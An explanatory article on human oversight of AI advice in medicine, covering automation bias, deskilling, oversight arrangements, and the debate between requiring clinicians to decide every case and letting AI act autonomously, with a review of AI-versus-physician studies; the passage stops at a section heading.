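# Human oversight of AI advice in clinical and public health decisions

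## AI advice in health care and the ways people control it

Human oversight of AI advice in health care means the ways people check, change or stop what an AI system recommends about someone's health. AI advice is any diagnosis, recommendation, risk score or message that an AI system produces for a person who may accept or reject it, such as a doctor, a nurse, a public health official or a patient at home. Clinicians get much of this advice through clinical decision support, which is software that gives them information or recommendations about a particular patient.

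Oversight needs to be studied separately from accuracy because an accurate system does not guarantee a good decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, starts from the premise that a model's accuracy does not establish that the clinicians who use it reason more accurately. They may accept its mistakes or reject its good suggestions.

### The kinds of advice

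AI image readers mark or score medical images. In MASAI, a randomised trial in the Swedish breast screening programme, one group of women had their mammograms read with AI support and the other had the standard double reading. The advice concerns only one question about one examination, and the radiologist can look at the same image and disagree.

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely an event is. Hospitals have used one to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sánchez cites an outside test of a sepsis model already in use, in which the model had an "area under the curve" of 0.63. This means that if one patient develops sepsis and another does not, the model gives the higher score to the patient who develops it about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Someone also has to decide how high a score must be before staff should act.

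Large language models (LLMs), AI models trained on text that answer questions in ordinary language, give more open-ended advice. A clinician can describe a puzzling patient to GPT-4, a model from OpenAI, and get back a list of possible diagnoses with a plan. Checking such an answer takes more work than checking a mark on an image, because the clinician has to think of what the list leaves out. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* notes that a fluent, coherent recommendation also reduces the effort people put into finding another interpretation, and that the fluency can hide how uncertain the model is.

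Patients also ask the same kind of model for advice, usually without a clinician involved. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* (van Zyl, 2026) reports that therapy and companionship were the most common use of generative AI in 2025. When no clinician is involved, someone who asks a chatbot about their low mood is the only person checking its advice.

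Other systems prepare or carry out an order. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* cites a tool from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, that searches a patient's data and fills in a set of orders in advance. It also mentions inbox tools that draft replies to patients and, in some configurations, send them. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Automation* that as AI moves from producing information to carrying out delegated actions, fewer steps separate its output from what happens to the patient, so governance has to do more.

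### One drug dose, from the record to the patient

Suppose a hospital patient needs vancomycin, an antibiotic whose dose depends on body weight and on how well the kidneys clear the drug. The hospital has software that suggests the dose. The suggestion might travel like this:

1. A nurse records the patient's weight, and the laboratory reports creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function. Either value may be old or wrong, and the software will calculate from it all the same. Staff can correct the record at this point.
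2. The software works out a dose. Nobody steps into the calculation itself, but the hospital chose the software, set its limits and can switch it off.
3. The prescriber sees the suggestion and accepts, changes or rejects it. A decision to depart from the AI's advice is an override.
4. A pharmacist reviews the order and can send it back.
5. The nurse who gives the infusion can hold it and ask.
6. The laboratory measures the drug in the patient's blood, and the clinicians adjust the next dose. This check comes too late for the doses already given, though it can keep an error from repeating itself.

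Arguments about oversight focus mostly on the prescriber's step, with some justification. *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (Goddard, 2012) cites a one-month study of 36,200 prescriptions in which 1.5% contained an error, a quarter of them serious. Of the serious errors, 58% began in the decision about what to prescribe and 42% in writing the order. A tool that advises on the decision can therefore reduce the larger source of serious errors, or add to it if its suggestions are bad.

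With a human in the loop, a person must approve each AI output before it takes effect. In the example, no order exists until the prescriber accepts the dose. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* calls this the advisory level, where the clinician reviews the recommendation before any action and the software changes nothing by itself.

With a human on the loop, the AI acts while a person watches and can intervene. The software would enter the dose and adjust it as new blood results arrived, while a pharmacist monitored the patients on a screen and stepped in when something looked wrong.

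An AI system is autonomous if its output takes effect without a person approving each case. The pharmacist at the screen is therefore watching an autonomous system, but such a system can also run with nobody watching at the time. One autonomous system screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. In the 900-participant trial that Sánchez describes, it gave its result without a specialist re-reading the images at the point of care.

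In practice, the arrangements overlap. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, which deals with robots in clinical care, describes a spectrum from direct control by clinicians through occasional intervention to supervision. It also warns against using a single autonomy label, which can hide who approves high-risk actions and who can override the system. In the vancomycin case, for example, if the prescriber's approval is removed, dosing becomes autonomous at that step, but the pharmacist and the nurse can still stop the dose. A hospital would be unwise to count them as a check on the AI, though, unless the order shows where the dose came from.

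### What "oversight" can mean

People use the word for three different activities, and a good deal of disagreement about AI in medicine comes from mixing them up.

The prescriber approves a case when they review and accept the AI's vancomycin dose. This protects the patient, but it does little to reveal a fault that shows only across many patients, such as a tendency to overdose people of low body weight, because each prescriber sees only a handful of the doses and each dose may look reasonable.

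Supervising a system means following its results over time and correcting, restricting or withdrawing it when needed. The sepsis model shows why approving individual cases cannot replace this supervision. Clinicians can recognise an output that plainly contradicts a patient's condition, but Sánchez notes that routine use did not reveal that the model's scores had drifted from the actual risk across the whole group of patients. Yang et al. (2026) observe that the governance of clinical AI increasingly includes monitoring after a product reaches the market.

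Regulators, and hospitals when they buy, first decide whether a system may be used at all. The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a think tank's draft for American legislatures, would create a Board of Autonomous Medical Practice to make this decision for autonomous AI. The board would license systems by class and level of autonomy, and would have to decide within 90 days of a complete application. It would need a two-thirds majority of its members to adopt any rule that restricted what AI may do or limited entry to the market. This requirement would tilt the board towards letting systems in.

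The American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) asks for all three activities in its proposed policies. It wants people with the right expertise to have power over a system's design, clinical use and governance, and over what the organisation learns from it. It considers oversight by industry or clinicians alone inadequate. It also wants regulators to apply the most scrutiny to systems that act directly on patient data without a clinician in between.

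These activities achieve little if the person lacks the means to do them. A prescriber who clicks "accept" two hundred times a day is formally a human in the loop, but Tambone and colleagues hold that meaningful oversight requires competence and independent judgement, which formal presence does not provide.

### How people go wrong with automated advice

The study of such failures began in aviation. Flying a plane by hand demands continuous attention, so fatigue became a danger on long flights. *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* says that the autopilot made flying safer by reducing this danger, but that automation can also make people complacent and less inclined to cross-check.

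Psychologists working with NASA coined the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking, even against other evidence. The term dates from at least 1996, when it appeared in the subtitle of *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, although Goddard's thesis traces it to a 1999 paper. Automation bias produces errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the automation gave no prompt. A prescriber commits the first kind by accepting a full dose of vancomycin although the chart shows failing kidneys. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article on medication safety, gives an example of the second kind, in which a warning about an excessive dose never appears, so nobody responds to the danger.

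*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students did simulated flight tasks that required them to respond to 100 events on their instruments. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers made the aid miss six events and give a wrong instruction on six others, and they told the students that the aid could fail but the instruments were always right. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Overall, however, students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events, about 89 compared with 84 for those without it.

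These were undergraduates at a desktop simulator, with no passengers or careers at risk, so the rates are weak evidence about pilots and weaker evidence about doctors. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) examined the question in health care in *Automation bias*, a systematic review that appeared in print in 2012. They retrieved 13,821 papers from several fields and kept 74. Most research found that decision support improved performance overall, but it often overlooked the new errors that the software could introduce. Conditions that influenced the bias included workload, complex tasks and lack of time. Remedies included training, emphasising the user's accountability and changing how the software displays its advice. Later work, such as *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* by Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), examined the bias in particular clinical tasks.

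The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is known to be more accurate. Goddard's thesis discusses a similar problem, in which users ignore helpful advice from a computer, under the older names "disuse" and "errors of dismissal". A high rejection rate does not prove aversion, because rejecting a useless alert is good judgement. Goddard notes that clinicians routinely silence or ignore alarms, for reasons that include unsuitable content and interruptions to their work. Telling aversion from good judgement requires knowing how often the rejected advice was right.

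Calibrated trust lies between the two failings. It means relying on advice more or less according to how reliable it is in the case at hand. The individual case matters because people can trust an aid too little on average and still follow its wrong advice. The students in Skitka's study estimated that the aid's instructions were accurate about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. A general warning that the software makes mistakes may therefore not help much. Sánchez describes calibrated reliance as a way of working, in which the clinician forms a view before consulting the system, treats the output as one piece of evidence and looks into any disagreement.

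Software has to show doctors when it is uncertain so that they know when to check its answer. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, describes a model that assigns a 52% probability to one cell type and 48% to another, then reports only the likelier one. A doctor who sees only that answer cannot know that the result was nearly evenly split and needed a second look.

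Deskilling is the loss of a clinician's unaided ability through reliance on a tool. Van Zyl attributes deskilling in diagnosis to clinicians forming and testing fewer hypotheses of their own when they rely on automated suggestions. Trainees may never acquire the skill at all. The evidence from practice is thin so far. In one colonoscopy study, doctors working without AI found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterward. Sánchez treats this only as a signal, because a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. If the effect is real, it undermines oversight. Gitau points out that a pathologist who hands routine work to the AI may gradually lose the skill needed to notice when the AI is wrong.

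### The positions in dispute

Some hold that a clinician should decide every case. AMIA asks for continuing human engagement at any point of care, and Gitau cites the World Health Organization's principle that the final decision should stay with humans. Others would let AI act alone where it does better. Ezekiel Emanuel, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, takes this view in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, an interview with Southwick (2026). He projects that AI will be ready for some medical tasks by 2030 and thinks human review could make results worse as the models become more accurate. A third position is that AI's autonomy should vary by task. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI*, for example, sorts tasks into four tiers by risk, urgency, how easily someone can verify the output, and how much depends on a physician's knowledge of the context, and it keeps the most serious decisions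 with physicians.

The disagreements are partly about facts: whether clinicians notice wrong advice, whether a clinician with AI does better than AI alone, and whether organizing the review better would change either answer. Others concern what should earn a clinician's or a patient's trust, what can replace the clinician when a person asks a chatbot at home, and who is responsible for harm from wrong advice, whether or not someone approved it.

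## The case for a clinician deciding every case

The World Health Organization (WHO) and the two largest American physicians' organizations to take a position on AI all want humans to keep control of medical decisions. Their reasons partly concern AI's mistakes, but some would still apply if AI became more accurate than any doctor.

### What the medical bodies ask for

The American Medical Association (AMA) took its strongest position in June 2026. Awesome Capital's *AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) reports that AMA delegates told the association's leadership to lobby for laws requiring AI tools to be "used at the direction of the treating physician".

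In August the AMA and the Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) published a softer framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (AMA, 2026). It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: keeping patients' trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgment, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the use of technology and preparing future physicians. Under the framework, AI may find patterns and supply information, while physicians balance competing risks and decide in light of each patient's circumstances and goals. Physicians are also expected to help work out which responsibilities they should keep and which ones other staff, patients or technology can safely support. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, was blunter in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (Owens, 2026), saying that as things are today, physicians have to be in the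 loop.

The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, adopted a policy in 2024 that AI should "complement and not supplant" the decisions of physicians and other clinicians, even though it may sometimes outperform them (Centor, Daneshvar and Pandita, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, 2024). The ACP's main reason is that incomplete or flawed data can produce bad output that misleads the physician, though this reason weakens as the tools improve.

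A 2026 ACP ethics paper adds reasons that better tools would not remove as easily. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), the ACP holds that AI cannot be accountable to patients, appreciate what they value over time or form a therapeutic alliance with them. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) reports that the paper does allow autonomous AI in rare cases, for simple, low-risk decisions, provided a clinician can always be brought in.

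WHO made protecting human autonomy the first principle of its 2021 guidance, arguing that people must remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions (UN News, *WHO guidance on Artificial Intelligence to improve healthcare, mitigate risks worldwide*, 2021). WHO says this could involve, for example, deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision and varying how much discretion humans keep (Diplomatic Courier, *WHO issues guidelines for ethical AI in health sector*). On that reading, a health ministry could let a screening system run without case-by-case approval and still respect the principle, as long as people chose this and could reverse it. Only the AMA's June resolution comes close to requiring a clinician in every case.

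### The accountability argument

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard Medical School defend the clinician's role in a commentary published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) quotes its main steps. The two doctors accept that AI can already match or beat physicians at some tasks, including diagnosis from written cases and health records. Their argument is about what happens after the diagnosis:

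1. Choosing care means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept. Surgery, drugs and waiting each expose the patient to different harms.
2. No choice is correct apart from the patient's aims. Guidelines and trials lean towards the populations that researchers studied, while real patients often have several illnesses, difficult social circumstances or goals that no trial measured. Departing from the technically correct answer is therefore often good medicine.
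3. Someone must answer for the choice. This matters most when a doctor departs from the guideline and cannot simply point to it if the patient does badly.
4. Only a person with a stake in the outcome can answer for it. Parsons and Rodman think a clinician who will have to answer weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose". A clinician who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went wrong.

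They conclude that the clinician's lasting role is accountability, which AI cannot take over however accurate its diagnoses become. This is conditional on the clinician still reasoning about the decision as well as having a stake in it.

The claims about risk and patients' aims are hard to dispute. The claim about having a stake is more open to question, and it combines two ideas. The first is that people are motivated to choose better when they will have to answer for the outcome. Researchers could test this, and the results might not favour doctors, because fear of blame can also push a doctor to order a needless scan or follow a guideline that does not suit the patient.

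The other idea is that answering for a decision means explaining it to the patient, accepting blame and perhaps losing a licence, and software cannot do these things however well it chooses. *Beyond the Exam*, a paper on governing autonomous clinical AI, relies on a similar idea when it proposes keeping some decisions under human authority whatever AI proves able to do. The idea is a good reason to require that some person answer for the decision, but it does not show that the person has to be the treating doctor.

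### A patient whom the guideline does not fit

*Dr. ChatGPT is getting good at diagnosing*, an essay by Parsons for a general audience, describes a case that helps to test the argument. Tomás is 68 and has advanced heart failure. A biopsy has found a slow-growing cancer confined to his prostate. He can have surgery or radiation, which could cause incontinence and changes to sexual function, or he can have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. Parsons cites a study that followed more than 82,000 men with early prostate cancer for 15 years. Fewer than 3 in 100 died of the cancer whichever option they chose, though it was about twice as likely to spread in men who chose monitoring.

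Tomás's doctor has treated his heart failure for years and knows that it threatens him sooner than the tumour does. She also knows that he saw radiation leave a friend diminished. She recommends monitoring, and he is relieved. Another patient, Marcus, has the same biopsy result but no other serious illness, and he cannot bear to leave a cancer untreated. He chooses treatment, which Parsons also considers reasonable.

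An AI tool might have recommended radiation for Tomás because a guideline favoured it for most men with his tumour. A test that scored treatment by agreement with the guideline would count his doctor's choice as an error. But it is less clear which part of her decision only a human could have made.

The case for requiring a clinician's decision is weakest for diagnosis. If AI read biopsies more accurately than pathologists did, the accountability argument would give no reason to prefer the pathologist's reading. Whyte seems to accept this when he tells Owens that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine.

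Weighing Tomás's aims is more complicated. His heart will probably kill him before the cancer does, and an AI system with his records might predict that well. The records probably don't mention his friend's radiation, but a system could ask him about his fears. Parsons objects that AI does not know what a patient has been through or which trade-offs he will accept. A longer conversation could supply some of that information, but only Tomás, not the doctor or the software, can judge how much incontinence matters to him against a small chance of dying from the cancer.

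A patient may well want a person to help him think over a decision, but that person may not have to be a specialist. In *JAMA essay argues that AI will be better than docs*, the oncologist Vinay Prasad guesses that end-of-life conversations take up about 5% of an oncologist's week, and suggests that a nurse or a general doctor could often comfort the patient instead.

The strongest reason to have a human decide is that someone has to answer for the decision. If the cancer spreads in four years, Tomás will want to know why he went untreated, and someone will have to reconsider the plan with him. The tool could print out its reasons, but it would face no consequences for being wrong. His doctor also needs to have weighed some of the considerations herself, because she cannot honestly defend a choice she never thought through.

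The argument therefore supports having a clinician decide cases like this one, where choosing between reasonable options means trading one harm for another. It gives much less support to having a clinician approve every AI output, since some outputs, such as a clear result from an eye-screening system, usually involve no such trade-off.

### Objections and replies

A prescriber who clicks "accept" two hundred times a day has final authority in name only. Those who want a clinician to decide every case concede much of this. The ACP's policy paper, as Centor and colleagues reproduce it, acknowledges that experts are as prone as beginners to rely too much on automated systems, and that training mostly fails to change this. A DiMe report written with the AMA accepts that physicians remain responsible for decisions that AI influences, even though they cannot always see the system's limits and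 failures.

Parsons and Rodman can reply that they do not count a signature without reasoning as ownership. But then their whole position depends on working conditions. The ACP's ethics paper addresses this problem by asking that time saved by AI go into better visits rather than more patients, as epocrates reports. If a hospital fills the saved time with extra appointments, its doctors still have formal authority, but the reason for giving it to them is gone.

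Other critics would move the burden from the doctor to an organisation. A hospital or a company can pay compensation, correct a faulty tool or stop using it, and has more control over the tool than a doctor who sees only its output. Researchers at Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin argue that doctors are unrealistically expected to know when to trust AI and when to override it (McCombs School of Business, *Who's to Blame When AI Makes a Medical Error?*). One of them, Christopher Myers, compares this to expecting pilots to design their own aircraft in flight (Medical Economics, *Are physicians responsible for AI errors*). The researchers want health care organisations to provide training, feedback and support.

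A defender of Parsons and Rodman could answer that a company can account for its tool's results across thousands of patients, but it never talked with Tomás and agreed to leave his tumour alone. This is a good argument against making a distant vendor responsible for the decision. It is weaker against making a hospital responsible, because the hospital could appoint someone other than the doctor to discuss the choice with the patient and take responsibility for it. The ACP's policy asks for developers to be accountable for how their models perform, which suggests that responsibility can be shared.

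The objection about access is harder to answer. If a clinician must make every decision, people who cannot see one get no decision. Zivian Health, which has a commercial interest, complains that patients should not have to wait until the profession feels emotionally ready for a tool that may help them. Emanuel, who favours autonomous AI, thinks that ignoring the evidence for it could keep "untold numbers of Americans" from better health. The internist who quotes him in The Blaze's *AI doesn't know you, but a good physician does* (2026) replies that this evidence comes largely from small observational studies and simulated cases. Dr Payne adds in The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, that AI will not make up for a shortage of health workers and that introducing it puts heavy stress on staff.

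These are good reasons to doubt promises that AI will fix access, but they do not help a person whose only alternative to the AI's advice is no advice. The accountability argument does not help either, because it explains why an accountable decision is better than an unaccountable one of similar quality, and this person cannot get an accountable decision. Even the ACP's exception for simple, low-risk decisions assumes that the patient can reach a clinician if necessary.

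Doctors also have an interest in whether a clinician must decide every case. The AMA and DiMe subtitled their framework "An Enduring Scope of Practice", a term for the range of work a profession's members may do. In the agenda for a May 2026 working session (DiMe, 2026), the organisers planned to describe physicians' "non-delegable responsibilities", so they assumed from the start that some existed. The roadmap that accompanies the framework calls for regulation that supports physician-led care, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

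Physicians reply that someone with an interest will shape AI's role in any case. KevinMD's *Why physician-led AI adoption is essential for health care* (2026) argues that if physicians do not lead, vendors, insurers and technology companies will. The other side has interests too. Southwick notes that Emanuel's co-authors include a venture capitalist who invested early in OpenAI and the head of a virtual clinic. These interests do not refute anyone's argument, but they are a reason to look closely at the step from "a person must answer" to "a physician must lead", because the profession gains from that step and Parsons and Rodman's premises do not establish it.

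### What physicians say about final authority

In a survey by Sermo, an online platform for physicians, 99% of respondents agreed that physicians should keep final authority over AI-assisted clinical recommendations. Sermo's *AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up* also reports that 53% chose mandatory physician review as the most important safeguard, while 20% chose regulatory oversight. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that no respondent wanted AI to manage routine clinical decisions without a physician's oversight.

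Support for reviewing every recommendation was much lower, with 42% saying a physician should always review AI recommendations before patients see them. Another 49% would let some reach patients directly in low-risk or very specific circumstances, and 9% would allow this in most situations. Most respondents wanted the final say but did not insist on reviewing every recommendation. This is closer to the ACP's position than to a strict rule that a clinician must decide every case.

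Sermo surveyed only 116 clinicians in the United States, within five hours on 30 July 2026. It calls them physicians, although they included nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Even with a random sample of that size, the 42% figure would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Sermo does not report how many would keep final authority if AI alone gave patients better results, the case on which the two sides disagree.

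The AMA's own 2026 survey was far larger, with 1,685 answers to one question in its *Physician AI sentiment report*. The split was similar on a narrower issue. Nearly half of the physicians strongly opposed patients using AI to interpret radiology or pathology results without a physician, according to AuntMinnie's *Physicians mixed on patient use of AI to interpret radiology results*.

Sermo's respondents agreed less about who should be accountable for harm from AI medical advice, with 29% choosing regulators and 27% choosing physicians, while about 89% thought developers should share responsibility. The contrast with the 99% may be smaller than it looks, because AI medical advice includes answers that patients get from a chatbot without telling a doctor. Even so, Parsons and Rodman justify the clinician's authority by the clinician's accountability, and the survey offers little evidence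 that clinicians see the two as inseparable.

Doctors' use of AI does not follow Parsons and Rodman's distinction between diagnosis and treatment either. EMARKETER reports that in the AMA survey, 30% of the physicians who used AI had it create treatment plans, and 17% used it to assist with diagnosis.

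## The case for AI acting alone on tasks it does better

The fullest recent argument for letting AI work without a clinician's approval is *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (August 2026), by Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla. They wrote it for JAMA, which the AMA publishes, after reviewing research since January 2024 that compared AI with physicians.

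TecnoAndroid's *IA autonoma in medicina* reports that in the 2010s Vinod Khosla repeatedly told Emanuel that AI would do 85% of doctors' work by 2035, and Emanuel called this nonsense. He began to reconsider when Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, sent him the manuscript of *A Giant Leap*. Wachter predicts that the best care will come from physicians who use AI, and that AI alone will be medicine's "economy class". Emanuel and his co-authors think AI alone will probably give better care than physicians who use it.

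### From better performance to fewer human checks

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) begins with the claim that generative AI already matches or beats licensed physicians at five tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic diseases. The only chronic diseases it lists are high cholesterol and related conditions, osteoarthritis, diabetes and breast cancer.

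Proponents of letting AI act alone expect the gap between its performance and physicians' to widen, because AI is improving quickly and physicians who rely on it may lose skill. The evidence of lost skill is thin, but the gap would widen even if physicians' skill stayed the same.

The authors then make a contentious claim, that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, adding a human to correct it will probably make the results worse. They cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with human-AI teams and compare medicine with chess. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and by 2017 computers alone were better than the best human-computer teams.

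Emanuel explained the reasoning to Southwick using the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. In 10,000 cases, it would make 10 mistakes. If a physician corrected all 10 but also replaced 1% of the right answers with wrong ones, the review would introduce about 100 new mistakes, and patients would have done better without it.

Human review reduces the number of mistakes only if (1 − *a*) × *c* is larger than *a* × *m*, where *a* is the AI's accuracy, *c* is the correction rate (the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer replaces with right ones), and *m* is the mistaken override rate (the share of right outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones).

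Physician review can easily reduce the number of mistakes even when an AI is right 88% of the time. The AI would make 1,200 mistakes in 10,000 cases. A physician who corrected only a quarter of them, and wrongly changed 1% of the right answers, would remove 300 mistakes and add 88. So an AI can be better than the average physician and still benefit from that physician's review, if the physician has some ability to tell which answers are wrong. This calculation counts every mistake equally, but a hospital might accept several needless tests to prevent one fatal dose.

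If the authors are right, a rule that puts a human in every loop will eventually harm patients. They forecast that superior autonomous AI will probably be ready for real cognitive work in "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030". In the passage Owens quotes, they ask policymakers and physicians to prepare urgently for questions of liability, regulation, payment and training. As epocrates points out, payers currently have no category for care without a clinician, and the law assumes that a human is supervising. Khosla's later essay *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI* goes a little further, asking for willingness to experiment with "models that put AI in control".

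### Four comparisons with physicians

Four studies illustrate the evidence for the claim about present performance. Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues tested AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text, in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (2025). Microsoft tested its Diagnostic Orchestrator, which has several AI agents work on a diagnosis together. Peter Brodeur and colleagues tested o1-preview, an OpenAI model trained to work through a problem in steps, and published the results in *Science* in 2026. Hindustan Times' *Will AI diagnose your next disease?* describes their emergency department experiment. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues tested MIRA, which orders tests and treatments inside a simulated hospital record system, in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (2026).

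| System | Cases | What the physicians could use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE | 159 consultations with trained actors | A text chat with a time limit | Specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures |
| Diagnostic Orchestrator | 56 difficult written cases | No colleagues, textbooks or internet | AI right about four times as often |
| o1-preview | 76 past emergency cases | Records only, with no access to the patient | AI right or very close in 67%; two physicians in 55% and 50% |
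| MIRA | 311 past hospital cases | The same simulated patient and tools as MIRA | MIRA right in 87.8%; two groups of physicians in 78.1% and 71.1% |

Nobody treated a patient on the AI's advice in any of these studies.

In the AMIE study, actors held each consultation twice, once with the AI and once with one of 20 primary care physicians, without knowing which was which. Emanuel and his co-authors cite the study to argue that AI is better at gathering information, because specialists judged AMIE's questions about the patient's complaint favourably 97% of the time and the physicians' questions 50% of the time.

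Tu and colleagues also gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' conversations, and it diagnosed about as well from those as from its own. They concluded that the physicians had gathered roughly as much useful information as AMIE had, but that AMIE interpreted it better. The study is therefore good evidence that AMIE is better than physicians at diagnosis, but much weaker evidence that it is better at taking a history.

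The set-up also favoured AMIE. The physicians were unused to consulting by text chat and had only two practice sessions. AMIE wrote longer replies, which may have made it seem more caring. Only ten of the scenarios featured patients with no worrying new diagnosis, although primary care consists mostly of ruling out disease.

Researchers later tried a newer version of AMIE in a real clinic, where it took histories from patients before their urgent care appointments. According to *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), nobody had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. But the physicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. A plan can seem excellent but be impossible for the patient or clinic to carry out, and an actor playing the patient has no reason to discover this.

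Researchers have also tested AMIE on managing disease over time. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, each actor returned for three text chats, usually about two days apart. This design can test whether AMIE changes a plan sensibly when new information arrives, but not whether a patient's diabetes is better controlled a year later.

Microsoft's result is the most lopsided, but the test conditions explain an unknown part of it. The AI had a budget of $8,000 for tests and spent less per case than the physicians, $2,396 against $2,963, according to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026). However, the physicians worked without the textbooks and colleagues they would normally consult on difficult cases. The study shows that the AI beats a physician relying on memory and reasoning alone, and leaves open how far it would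 beat the same physician working normally.

The emergency department experiment used the notes available at triage, when staff first assess a patient and know little. The model's lead over the better physician amounts to about nine patients. Seampoint's blog post *The AI-Beats-Doctors Study Didn't Measure ER Medicine* objects to news reports that called the experiment a trial, because it used past records from one hospital. The model also did well in the researchers' five other experiments, including one on what to do next for a patient. But Thomas Buckley, one of the lead researchers, says in TechTarget's *AI shows promise in clinical reasoning, but human oversight remains critical* that AI is still "very far" from reproducing all of a physician's reasoning, which may draw on a physical examination or images. He asks for clinical trials.

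MIRA's test was the fairest to the physicians, because they worked under the same conditions as the AI. One group consisted of four board-certified physicians, and the other included four residents and did worse. MIRA and the physicians all questioned a second AI model, which played the patient and answered from the real patient's written history. MIRA requested 51% of the blood tests that the hospital had run, compared with 28% for the board-certified group, and this may account for some of its lead.

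The cases covered only eight conditions. The records come from a widely used public dataset, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of them. The study treated the diagnosis in the hospital's discharge record as the correct answer. MIRA was therefore better than the physicians in the simulation at reaching the diagnosis made by the physicians who had treated the real patient.

Ferber and colleagues also tested whether a modified MIRA would admit the right patients. It never sent home anyone who needed admission, but it admitted 6 of 20 patients with a clot in the lung who could have gone home. They present MIRA as a possible partner for physicians and want it tested in real hospitals before anyone relies on it.

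Emanuel and his co-authors cite at least one trial in which AI adjusted real patients' treatment. In 2023, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care from physicians. This is stronger evidence than any of the simulations, but it covers a much smaller task. Blood sugar readings quickly show whether an insulin dose is working, and few medical decisions provide such clear feedback.

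### Curated facts and doormen

Wachter answered the essay on his website and then published a response from Emanuel and Baker-Butler. The two sides agree on a good deal. In a passage that Emanuel and Baker-Butler quote in Wachter's *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (2026), Wachter accepts that AI will often outperform humans when it has "a curated set of facts", and that doctors may sometimes get in the way.

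Wachter objects that a written case has already been filtered. Whoever wrote it up decided which details matter, such as a headache but not a holiday, while a patient often cannot tell. He cites an Oxford study in which AI diagnosed much less well when laypeople questioned it than when it was given written cases. He expects AI to learn to sort out messy cases eventually, so the dispute on this point is mostly about timing.

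Emanuel and Baker-Butler reply that the Oxford participants were describing someone else's symptoms. One participant was told that a patient had the worst headache of their life, but typed "bad headache". Emanuel and Baker-Butler think the patient would not have made that mistake. They also cite the AMIE ratings and a study of 461 real visits in which an AI's treatment recommendations were better than those of physicians who could see the AI's recommendations.

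The real visits are a proper answer to Wachter, as far as one study can be, but the AMIE ratings are not, because the actors worked from prewritten cases. AMIE also diagnosed less accurately when simulated patients had poor English literacy, and such patients are among the least likely to present their facts in good order. Chess is similarly a doubtful guide, because both players can see the whole board.

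Wachter also argues that physicians do more than diagnose and choose treatments. Expensive buildings still employ doormen, whom people once expected automatic doors to replace, because doormen also take in parcels, feed pets and listen to complaints. Physicians, likewise, tell patients that they are dying and help them make hard choices.

Emanuel and Baker-Butler answer that keeping a doorman does not kill anyone. They say physicians make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year and prescribe potentially harmful drugs to 15–35% of older people living outside institutions. They compare physician review to keeping people at the wheel of cars with automatic safety features. By their account, those cars kill 70% more people than Waymo's driverless cars would.

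These figures show how much room there is for improvement, but not that AI would make fewer mistakes with the same patients. Emanuel himself told Southwick that nobody knows exactly how often doctors misdiagnose. In comparing AI with Waymo, the authors assume what they need to establish, because Waymo's cars have a record on public roads and no AI has a comparable record of running a clinic alone.

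The doorman comparison supports keeping physicians in medicine, but not letting them overrule the AI. A physician could explain a prognosis and comfort the family without the power to change the diagnosis.

The two roles are harder to separate in treatment. As Tomás's case showed, a physician who helps a patient choose must sometimes be able to set aside the recommended treatment.

### Whether better scores mean healthier patients

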